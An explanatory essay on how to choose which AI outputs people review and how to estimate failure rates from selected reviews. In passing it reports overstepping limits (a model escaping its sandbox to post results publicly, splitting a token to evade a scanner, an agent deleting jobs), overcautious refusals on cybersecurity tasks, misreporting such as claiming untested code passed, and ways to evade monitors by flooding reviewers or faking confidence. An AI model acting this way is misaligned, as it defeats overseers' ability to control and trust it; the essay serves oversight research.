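Suppose a model estimates a 0.7 chance that a patient has fluid around a lung. A radiologist's reading would raise this to 0.9 with probability 0.6, or lower it to 0.4 with probability 0.4. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, so treatment is the better choice whenever the chance of fluid is above 0.5, as it is with the model's estimate alone.

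If the reading raises the chance to 0.9, treatment is still right and boundary regret is zero. If it lowers the chance to 0.4, the expected reward is 0.6 for not treating and 0.4 for treating, so boundary regret is 0.2. The probability of the lower reading is 0.4, so the expected boundary regret before anyone asks the radiologist is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

Now suppose that correctly treating a sick patient earns 5 points, because a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary treatment. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the chance of disease is above one in six. Both 0.9 and 0.4 are above that, so the hospital would treat either way and the second opinion is worth nothing, even though the radiologist knows as much as before.

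Shah and colleagues prove that the value of asking for a second opinion equals the expected boundary regret. A second opinion can raise or lower the probability, but the average change is zero (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, the original probability). Someone who always keeps the original action therefore gets the same average result with or without the opinion, so any gain must come from cases where the action changes. Expected boundary regret can replace the first three factors in the review-value formula because it already combines how likely a change is with how much it helps.

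### Choosing which X-rays a radiologist reads

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, which five radiologists had already read for five conditions. An image classifier estimated the probability of each condition, and each method chose a share of the images on which to consult one radiologist. The majority view of the other four served as the truth.

Margin here means the distance between the classifier's probability and the probability at which the best action changes. Learning to defer trains a second model to decide, case by case, whether the first model should act or hand over to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) describes one version. The second model here learned from cases in which consulting the radiologist had led to a better decision than the classifier's own.

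The table shows the average gain in reward per image when the radiologist read a fifth of the images, compared with no review.

| How the images were chosen | All errors equally costly | Missed disease five times as costly | False alarm five times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary regret | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Margin | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Entropy | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| Learning to defer | 0.070 | 0.188 | 0.002 |
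| Random | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

When missing disease and treating unnecessarily are equally harmful, margin and entropy select the same images, because the best action changes at a disease probability of 0.5, where entropy is highest. When missing disease is more harmful, the best action changes at one in six instead. Margin then selects images near one in six, but entropy still selects images near 0.5, where the hospital would treat the patient anyway.

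When false alarms are treated as worse than missed cases, the decision point is a probability of five in six. The classifier seldom gave probabilities that high, and the radiologists' readings seldom moved a case past that point, so reviewing cases helped very little. In the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the classifier disagreed most, 97% still had an estimated boundary regret of zero, so a team that chose those cases for review would have wasted nearly all of its reviews.

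Boundary regret clearly beat margin only when the errors had equal costs, where it did better for 22 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Boundary regret requires a record of how the reviewer has responded to similar cases. A team without that record could get most of the benefit from margin, which requires only the model's probabilities and the relative costs of the errors.

Learning to defer did slightly worse than random choice when errors were weighted equally, and almost as well as the best method when missed disease was weighted more heavily. It had only about 350 images per combination for training and testing, and a second version using a different kind of classifier came closer to boundary regret, so the poor result may be due more to scarce data than to a weakness in the approach. But scarce data is normal in oversight, because a developer rarely has hundreds of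 reviewed cases for each reviewer and type of failure.

The classifier was also often wrong. When all errors counted equally, reviewing 100 randomly chosen images improved about 38 more decisions than it made worse. Most outputs of a frontier model are acceptable, so random review would rarely help and a good ranking would matter more, but the errors would also be harder to predict.

### Evidence from breast screening

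Both of those studies replayed stored answers. The best evidence that a machine's scores can direct experts in practice comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

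| | Software-directed reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, reports this figure and the detection rates.

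The last row of the table shows the trial's main outcome, cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The difference could be due to chance, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. But the interval rules out an increase of more than 18%, which is below the trial's preset limit of 20%.

The trial tested the risk scores and the detection help together, so their effects can't be separated. Removing the second reader from most examinations is very unlikely to have increased cancer detection by itself. The extra detections probably came from the help with suspicious findings, or from radiologists looking harder at examinations with high scores. The trial does show that radiologists' reading could be cut by nearly half without detectable harm when software chose which examinations got a second reader.

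A developer that reads 50 transcripts a week can't expect the same safety as in Sweden, where a radiologist still looked at every mammogram and later diagnoses revealed many of the missed cancers. An AI model might also change its outputs to avoid being flagged, which a tumour doesn't do.

### From the monitor to the reviewer

At AI developers, a monitor often determines whether a person sees a transcript. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company changed what its monitor reads. OpenAI had been using a new model internally that could work alone for very long periods. During one task, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it offline, and posted the results on a public code-sharing website.

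In another case, a scanner blocked the model for including an access token, a kind of password, in a command. The model split the token in two and had the program join the pieces later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. A reviewer who receives a single flagged action may therefore have too little information to judge it.

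OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that works like this:

1. The monitor follows the whole session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting round a user's instruction or a safety limit.
2. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user.
3. The user looks at what the model has done and either stops the work or lets it continue.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though the company gives no figures. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. Ranking such a miss by its outcome understates the harm that a review could have prevented.

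Pausing a session makes correction more likely, because the reviewer can act before the damage spreads. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had posted publicly, but other people had already seen them and used the method in their own work.

Companies also use monitors offline, on transcripts of past actions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that outsiders can't tell how well this works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful behaviour, but not how many of the flagged attacks get past the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

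Each stage of monitoring can miss harmful sessions. Suppose a monitor reads half of all sessions and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads. A second filter passes 80% of those to reviewers, who recognise 80% of the harmful sessions they receive. Only 29% of harmful sessions then lead to any response (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8), despite the monitor's 90% detection rate. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

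### How much should a monitor pass on?

Lowering the monitor's threshold sends more harmful sessions to reviewers, but it also sends more harmless ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect on a reviewer who gets tired, using 125 deliberately hard-to-judge actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

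When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though nobody checked the rest. When the reviewer could do 50 reviews before tiring, the best share to send rose to 72%.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. When the software passed on 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 routine ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the software passed on 26%, the attack only began to succeed with about 100 routine actions.

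These results follow from the assumed decline in accuracy, which Turan didn't measure in people. The English breast-screening trial found no drop in detection within a batch, so real reviewers may stay accurate for much longer than the simulated one. Still, each review takes time and may also make the next one less accurate. A team can check for such a decline by comparing how many planted failures its reviewers catch early and late in a session.

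Sometimes far more outputs are flagged than people can read. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched its transcripts in two stages for models that had reached the open internet, and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At five minutes each, those would take more than 760,000 hours to read. Anthropic used its own models, along with tools that examine a model's internal activity, to work out what had happened. At that scale, ranking the flagged transcripts matters as much as flagging them.

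### Whose confidence should set the order?

Reviewers can also use the confidence a model reports in its own output. In clinical extraction, this is a reasonable first signal, even though it is often poorly calibrated, because the model's mistakes are unintentional. It is much weaker evidence when a model may be misleading its overseers. If low confidence triggers review, such a model can keep a harmful action from being reviewed by reporting high confidence.

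This can happen without an elaborate plan on the model's part. If training rewards outputs that reviewers leave alone, it could teach a model to sound certain. In OpenAI's split-token case, a model got around an automatic filter, although it openly explained what it was doing.

Even without any deception, choosing answers by confidence score worked little better than choosing at random in the review-budget benchmark. In a smaller test with 200 answers, half of them wrong, Park and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 40 to review. Random choice found about 20 of the 100 wrong answers, the confidence score found 24, and a separate language model that checked the answers found 36. Because the researchers planted the errors, this result is weaker evidence of how well a model's confidence tracks its own mistakes.

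An independent monitor helps most when it uses evidence that the overseen model doesn't control. For example, an agent may report that its code passed every test when its command log shows that it never ran them. A monitor that reads only the agent's report would miss this, however capable it was.

A second monitor adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of harmful sessions. If their misses are independent, 4% of harmful sessions get past both. If the second monitor misses half of the sessions that the first missed, 10% get past both.

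Different models often seem to make the same mistakes. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, a technical report from the security company Rival, had agents built on four models from three developers judge 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code. All four were wrong about 574 of the warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were unrelated. Almost half of the shared errors came from one collection of code whose reference answers may be wrong, but excluding it still left 309, compared with an expected 65. The models were older, and newer ones may share fewer errors or more.

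Disagreement between models is more useful, because at least one of them must be wrong. Dar found that agents with opposite verdicts had usually investigated the warning in much the same way. In one case, two agents read the same three files in the same order, but one called the code unsafe and the other called the warning a false alarm. In a case like that, a reviewer needs a clear standard for what counts as unsafe more than a longer search for evidence.

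A team can still add an output to the queue because the overseen model has low confidence in it. But if a monitor has flagged an output, the team should keep it in the queue even when the model's confidence is high. The team should also limit how many outputs it adds for low confidence, since otherwise a misleading model could overwhelm reviewers with harmless ones, as in Turan's flooding attack.

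### Reading one transcript from each group

Review value, boundary regret and monitor scores all depend on an estimate of what might go wrong. If nobody has thought of a type of failure, the monitor may give it a low score, and then no reviewer will see it. Reviewers can adapt diversity sampling to look for such failures by clustering similar transcripts and reading at least one from every cluster.

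Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts share an unknown fault. A reviewer who reads 20 transcripts at random has about a 4% chance of seeing one of them, and would need to read about 1,400 for a 95% chance. If software sorts the transcripts into 20 groups and the faulty ones form a group of their own, a reviewer who reads one from each group is certain to see a faulty one.

Dar's system, also named Taxi, groups the individual steps of a transcript, such as one message or one command. In its simplest form it works as follows:

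1. A language model turns the text of each step into a vector, so that steps with similar text lie close together.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups, each around its own average point.
3. A language model reads a few steps from each group and gives the group a name.

In a more careful version, a person also checks the steps farthest from each group's average. If these show a different activity from the steps at the centre, the group is probably a mixture and needs splitting.

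Dar describes five problems that users found this way. In one, a group of failed searches led them to a broken tool that had reported no matches when there were some. The agents had tried other approaches and often finished their tasks, so their results gave no sign of the fault. Another group contained steps in which agents had investigated things outside the limits of their task, though each of those runs had also counted as a success.

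These are anecdotes from the company that built the system. Dar doesn't say how many groups people read without finding anything, or how many problems they missed because of the grouping.

Grouping outputs can also leave many of them out. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology research, clustered written descriptions of the agents' failures. The 15 groups contained only 54% of the failed attempts, and three of the groups did not describe failures by the agents. A reviewer who read one example from each group would have seen none of the other 46%, which might include the strangest failures. When clustering leaves some outputs ungrouped, it makes sense to treat them as another group and read several of them.

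The groups also depend on what the software compares. In Dar's security example, grouping steps by their vectors mostly separated them by subject, such as database queries or web forms, while rules based on the wording separated them by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. If steps are grouped by subject, an agent that oversteps its instructions while working on a web form might go unnoticed among the other web-form steps. Grouping single steps would also work poorly in a case like OpenAI's split token, where the steps look ordinary and only their sequence is wrong.

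A model that is hiding something would try to make its transcripts resemble normal ones. If clustering puts 20 bad transcripts in a group of 500, reading one at random from that group finds a bad one only 4% of the time. Clustering is therefore better suited to failures that the model is not hiding.

People can also choose varied transcripts without clustering. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading transcripts of different lengths and scores. It also suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found an unintended shortcut. Rare but serious types of conversation need extra reading. If 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis, they should make up more than 5% of those a reviewer reads.

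In their example, a model had done worse than expected on a set of cybersecurity tasks. When they read some of its low-scoring transcripts, they found that it had refused to take certain steps, often describing them as too dangerous. They then searched all the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed many refusals that were worded differently. For language models that sort transcripts into types, they suggest including an "other" category with a written explanation, to capture new kinds of failure.

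Once a reviewer finds a new kind of failure, the team can write a check for it. Taxi tests each new check on transcripts known to contain the failure before anyone relies on it. OpenAI also turned the incidents with its long-running model into tests. Later cases then get a useful risk score, and the team can rank them for review as usual.

The new failure also needs to be classified and prioritized alongside earlier ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests starting with the 20 most recent failed runs, including apparent successes that nobody verified, and noting the first thing that went wrong in each. The team then reads about 100 varied runs and groups its notes into five to ten types of failure. The frequency of each type helps the team decide what to measure first, but the final priority depends on the consequences of the failure and the effort needed to fix it. For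 example, a broken search tool may appear in thousands of transcripts but take only an afternoon to fix, while a single run that ignored the limits of its task may deserve a full investigation.

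## Can selected reviews show how often a model fails?

Reading the riskiest transcripts first catches more bad outputs, but the share of bad outputs in that queue is a poor estimate of how often the model fails. In the earlier example of 1,000 clinical notes, labelling only the 100 hard ones gave an error rate of 40%, when the true rate was 4.9%.

### Why a test set has to be random

Selecting a test set by one model's uncertainty makes comparisons unfair to that model, even if every model is tested on the same notes. Suppose models A and B each get 5% of a hospital's notes wrong, and the test set consists of the notes on which A was least sure. A might get 30% of these wrong, while B, which has different weaknesses, gets 10% wrong. The hospital would then replace A with B, even though they are equally accurate across all its notes.

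A test set of uncertain notes can also make the measured error rate too low. If most of a model's errors are confident ones, such as reading every "MS" as morphine, the test set leaves most of them out. A standard correction can't fix this afterwards, because the size and direction of the bias depend on how well the model's confidence tracks its mistakes, which is one of the things the test is meant to measure.

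### Weighting each failure by its chance of selection

Selected labels can still measure a failure rate if the team picks them by a lottery with known odds. An item's inclusion probability, π, is its chance of selection. Inverse-probability weighting divides each failure that reviewers find by that chance:

Estimated number of failures = sum of 1/π over the failures found

A failing item that has probability π of being reviewed adds 1/π to the total if it is reviewed, and nothing otherwise. On average it adds π × 1/π = 1, so the total is right on average however much these probabilities differ between items.

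Suppose the clinician labels a random 50 of the 100 hard notes and a random 50 of the other 900. Their inclusion probabilities are 1/2 and 1/18, so their weights are 2 and 18. If the clinician finds 20 errors among the hard notes and one among the others, the estimate is 20 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 58 errors, or 5.8%. Without the weights it would be 21%. If the other 50 notes had contained no errors, the estimate would have been 4.0%. The true rate is 4.9%, so a single note with a weight of 18 moves the estimate from below the true rate to above it.

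If an item has no chance of being selected, whether it fails can't affect the estimated error rate, and no weighting can correct for that. Uncertainty sampling normally selects the most uncertain items with probability 1 and all others with probability 0, so its labels can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

Anthropic samples its internal traffic for automated monitoring at very different rates, which the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists. The last column of this table follows from the rate.

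| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Outputs that one finding stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | 100% | 1 |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from common coding agents | 25% | 4 |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 20 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | 5,000 |

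According to the blog, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic it samples at 0.2%.

With these rates, Anthropic could estimate how many outputs its monitors would flag if they checked every output. It couldn't estimate how many are actually bad, because a second filter and a summarising tool select the 50 or so transcripts that people read each week, and each transcript's chance of being selected is unknown. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also removed most of the real problems. To count failures, reviewers would need a random sample of what the filter discards.

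Some traffic has no chance of selection. The security blog describes an incident in which Anthropic wasn't logging an employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. thezvi suggests that a monitor could give every output a small random chance of being checked, however harmless it looks. That would meet the condition for inverse-probability weighting.

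### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 100 bad ones. They then read a random sample of 300 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs and find no bad ones.

The weighted estimate is 100 bad outputs, or 0.1%, because the flagged outputs have a weight of 1 and the audit adds nothing. But a clean audit of 300 is also quite likely when a few unflagged outputs are bad. If a share p of them are bad, the chance of finding none in 300 is

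(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on p. Dividing 3 by the number of clean reviews gives approximately the same bound. One per cent of 99,000 is 990, so up to about 990 bad outputs may remain unseen, and the overall failure rate could be between 0.1% and 1.1%.

The share of bad outputs that the monitor caught has an even wider possible range. It is 100% if there are no bad outputs besides the 100 it caught, but only 9% (100 of 1,090) if there are 990 others. The audit can't show where in that range the true share lies.

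A tighter bound requires many more reviews. To be 95% confident that at most 99 bad outputs remain, the team needs about 3,000 clean reviews, and for at most ten it needs about 26,000. At 50 reviews a week, 3,000 reviews would take more than a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every bad output they read. If they miss 30%, as people did with rare targets in the luggage experiment, 300 clean reviews count as only 210, and the number of bad outputs that may remain rises to about 1,400.

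An audit can concentrate on unflagged outputs that scored just below the monitor's threshold. Suppose 9,000 unflagged outputs have middling scores and 90,000 have low ones, and the team audits 150 from each group. This finds more failures than an even random sample would if the monitor's scores are roughly right. But with only 150 reviews from the group of 90,000, up to about 1,800 failures could remain there even if the audit finds none. A team that worries mainly about failures the monitor can't recognise is better off giving every unflagged output the same chance of review.

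### Combining a few human verdicts with many from an AI

An AI judge can assess all 100,000 outputs, but its count of failures may be biased, and a larger judge won't necessarily fix that. *Optimal Causal Annotations* (Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou, 2025) used notes that a nonprofit's caseworkers wrote about homeless people they visited on the street. The aim was to measure how far each client had progressed towards a housing application. Language models with 12 billion and 235 billion parameters both underestimated progress relative to the expert annotators. Training the smaller model on expert labels reduced the gap.

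Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels to measure the judge's bias and remove it. Let a verdict be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

Estimated failure rate = AI judge's rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on a random sample

Suppose the judge marks 8% of the 100,000 outputs as failures, and people review 500 outputs at random. The people find 35 failures (7%), and the judge marks 45 of the same 500 (9%). They disagree on 14 outputs, 12 that only the judge marked as failures and two that only the people did. The judge therefore overcounts by two percentage points, and subtracting that from its 8% rate on the full set gives an estimate of 6%. The human verdicts alone would have given 7%, because the judge marks a larger share of this sample as failures than of the full set.

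The estimate is also more precise. Its standard error is 0.74 percentage points, compared with 1.14 for the human verdicts alone, because the remaining uncertainty depends only on how the human and judge verdicts differ. Using human verdicts alone, the team would need nearly 1,200 reviews for the same precision.

A tuned version multiplies the AI verdicts in both parts of the formula by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 6.3% with a standard error of 0.66 percentage points. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the people's, the best λ would be close to 0, so they would do little harm to the estimate.

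The correction works only if the 500 outputs represent the full set. If people reviewed 500 flagged outputs instead, they would measure the judge's bias only on flagged outputs and subtract the wrong amount from the rest.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this correction with inverse-probability weighting, so that people can concentrate on the outputs where the judge seems unreliable:

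Estimated failure rate = average over all outputs of [AI verdict + (human verdict − AI verdict) / π]

The second term applies only to outputs that a person reviewed. For a fixed number of reviews, the best review probability π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind. This resembles uncertainty sampling, except that outputs are selected at random with probability π instead of by rank, and those with confident verdicts still have some chance of review.

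Suppose the judge is unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 outputs. The team reviews each of those with probability 0.3 and each of the other 9,000 with probability 0.02, for about 480 reviews in total. A confident misreading of "MS" now has a 2% chance of reaching a person. If it does, the correction counts for 50 outputs and moves the estimate by half a percentage point. The method therefore accounts for confident errors, but a few of them can make the estimate vary widely. Raising the minimum probability reduces this variation but leaves fewer reviews for the doubtful outputs.

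### How many labels should each group get?

An organisation usually wants failure rates for several kinds of output and has one pool of reviewers. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, build on a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

Number of labels for a group ∝ √(w × A / c)

Here w is how much an error in that group's estimate matters, and c is the cost of one label. A is the residual variance, the variation in human verdicts that the AI's predictions don't explain.

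The square root comes from diminishing returns. With n labels, the weighted squared error of a group's estimate is about wA/n. One more label reduces it by about wA/n² and costs c. If spending the same amount reduces error more in one group than in another, moving some of the budget to that group lowers the total error. At the best allocation, wA/(n²c) is therefore equal in all groups, and solving for n gives the rule. For example, if agent transcripts have 16 times the residual variance of chatbot replies and cost four times as much to label, people should label two transcripts for every reply.

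The rule can give a very different answer from the one that catches the most failures. Return to the monitor that flagged 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, and assume that 10% of flagged outputs and 0.1% of unflagged ones are bad. When the aim is a single overall failure rate, a group's importance is the square of its share of the outputs. Leaving the AI judge aside and treating all reviews as equally costly, the rule gives

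Flagged: √(0.01² × 0.09) = 0.003

Unflagged: √(0.99² × 0.001) = 0.031

So reviewers should read about ten unflagged outputs for every flagged one. With 1,300 reviews in total, they would read 114 flagged outputs and 1,186 unflagged ones, instead of the 1,000 and 300 in the example. If they found no bad outputs among those 1,186, at most about 250 could remain among all the unflagged outputs, instead of 990. But they would catch only about 11 of the 100 bad outputs the monitor had flagged.

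### A test of adaptive allocation

Nobody knows the residual variances in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method updates its estimate of a group's variance after each label and adds a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The next label goes to the group where it could plausibly reduce the error most per unit of cost. The margin stops the method from neglecting a group whose first few labels happened to agree.

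In synthetic experiments, this method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. With 2,000 labels, its expected error was 3.4% above the best possible, compared with 36.4% above for equal allocation.

On real data, the method saved much less, at most 4.5%. The data came from a survey that asked more than 2,000 people 68 questions, and a language model predicted each person's answers from their profile. The hardest question had ten times the residual variance of the easiest, but labels should be allocated in proportion to the square root of that variance, so the hardest question should get only about three times as many. The predictions also didn't help much, since the best λ ranged from 0 to 0.72. Even compared with equal allocation without AI, the method saved at most 6.9%.

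AI oversight might offer larger gains, because its tasks differ more in harm and reading time than survey questions do. When Ye and colleagues altered the survey so that importance, cost and difficulty all varied, the error was up to 40% lower than with equal allocation. They constructed those scenarios for the purpose, so the figure indicates what is possible more than what to expect.

Unlike uncertainty sampling, this method chooses how many people answer each question. It doesn't choose which people, so every question still gets a random sample of them.

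### Labelling for an estimate and labelling for a model

Selecting individual records can also make an estimate more precise, but the useful records include some that active learning would skip. Nwankwo and colleagues wanted to know how much street outreach improves clients' housing outcomes, which requires comparing clients who got more of it with similar clients who got less. They gave priority to records with uncertain outcomes, as active learning would, and also to clients whose level of outreach was unusual for people like them. If only one in ten clients of some kind received intensive outreach, each one who did has to count as ten in the comparison. A model may predict those clients' outcomes well, and uncertainty sampling would then give them no priority.

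In their procedure, experts label two batches. The first is chosen at random and shows how uncertain the outcomes are for different kinds of client. For the second, the researchers calculate the selection probabilities that would make the final estimate most precise, while keeping every probability above zero.

On simulated, retail and outreach data, this method needed 43% to 91% fewer labels than random sampling to give equally narrow confidence intervals. The savings are far larger than in the survey, probably because some records affect this kind of comparison so much more than others. Nwankwo and colleagues found the advantage over random sampling where clients' chances of treatment vary and the budget is small, which fits this explanation. A developer that only wants a failure rate shouldn't expect savings this large.

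### The contractor conversations

Anthropic's review of its contractor exchanges relied almost entirely on selected conversations. From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the biological-weapons classifiers and the logging on the company's human feedback platforms, so nothing the classifiers would have flagged reached a reviewer. The Next Web and thezvi both take their figures for the review from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and they give the same totals for people and exchanges.

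The model that searched the transcripts was Claude Sonnet 5, and staff read very different shares of what it flagged.

| Group | Transcripts | Read by staff | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ordinary contractor work | 62 | 62 | 1 |
| Flagged, deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers | 378 | 30, at random | 0.08 |
| Flagged, Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported | 0 |
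| Not flagged | Nearly all the rest | None reported | 0 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though they did find a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses.

Staff reviewed all 62 conversations in the first group, so the only uncertainty is whether they judged them correctly. The second group deserves more attention than it got. The Next Web reports a footnote in which Anthropic admits that, before April 2026, one of its vendors could probably have hired someone with bad intentions, and that a role provoking harmful answers would have been enough for that person's purposes. Their conversations would have looked like part of the job. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts in this group and found no bad ones, but that result is consistent with as many as 34 bad ones in the whole group. Reading the other 348 at five minutes each would take 29 hours and give a complete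 count.

Reviewing only the flagged conversations can't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed. A random audit wouldn't help much here. If 300 randomly chosen exchanges were all clean, there could still be up to about 1.3 million harmful ones, and lowering that limit to 100 would require reading about four million exchanges.

Measuring the search's catch rate would be far more informative. If Sonnet 5 flags a share r of harmful conversations, and its misses are unrelated to one another, the chance that it misses all of N harmful conversations is (1 − r)^N. Since staff found none among the 62, a known catch rate would limit how many there could have been in ordinary contractor work:

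| Catch rate | Number of harmful conversations that the clean result makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 or more |
| 50% | 5 or more |
| 10% | 29 or more |

Even a poor search with a known catch rate gives a much tighter limit than any random audit people could carry out. Anthropic could estimate the catch rate by planting harmful conversations among the transcripts. Contractors had also spent part of the eleven months trying to get harmful answers, and the share of those attempts that Sonnet 5 flagged would be a reasonable first estimate. The weak point is the assumption that misses are unrelated, since a person who wrote in code might escape detection every time.

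Another reason Anthropic thought the gap did little harm is that most of the conversations were short, and it believes that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. If so, a search that catches half of harmful conversations would miss all ten of one person's only about once in a thousand times, again if the misses are unrelated. Thezvi doubts that repeated exchanges are always needed, because someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it in a single conversation. The search would then have only one chance to catch that person, so its catch rate would matter much more.

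### When the list of transcripts is incomplete

These calculations all cover only the transcripts that somebody thought to include. Anthropic had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, so for that report all 133 million exchanges had an inclusion probability of zero.

The same problem affected the company's search for models that had broken into outside systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents across six runs (Anthropic, 2026). Searching was the right method for something so rare, since a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1% chance of including any of those runs. But an AI agent had compiled the list of transcripts, and it had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. That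 set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe. This is some evidence of a good catch rate, because a search that caught half of such incidents would find all four only 6% of the time. But four is a small number, and the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic also found that one set of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious of the four, because the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that the model was in a simulation and could do no real harm.

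Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. Two teams can also deliberately compile the same list to estimate how many sets are missing. Suppose one team lists 90 sets of transcripts from runs with internet access, and a second team, working from network records, lists 80, of which 72 are also on the first list. The second team found 72 of the first team's 90, so it seems to catch about 80%. If its 80 sets are about 80% of the total, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 98, which leaves about two sets that neither team has found.
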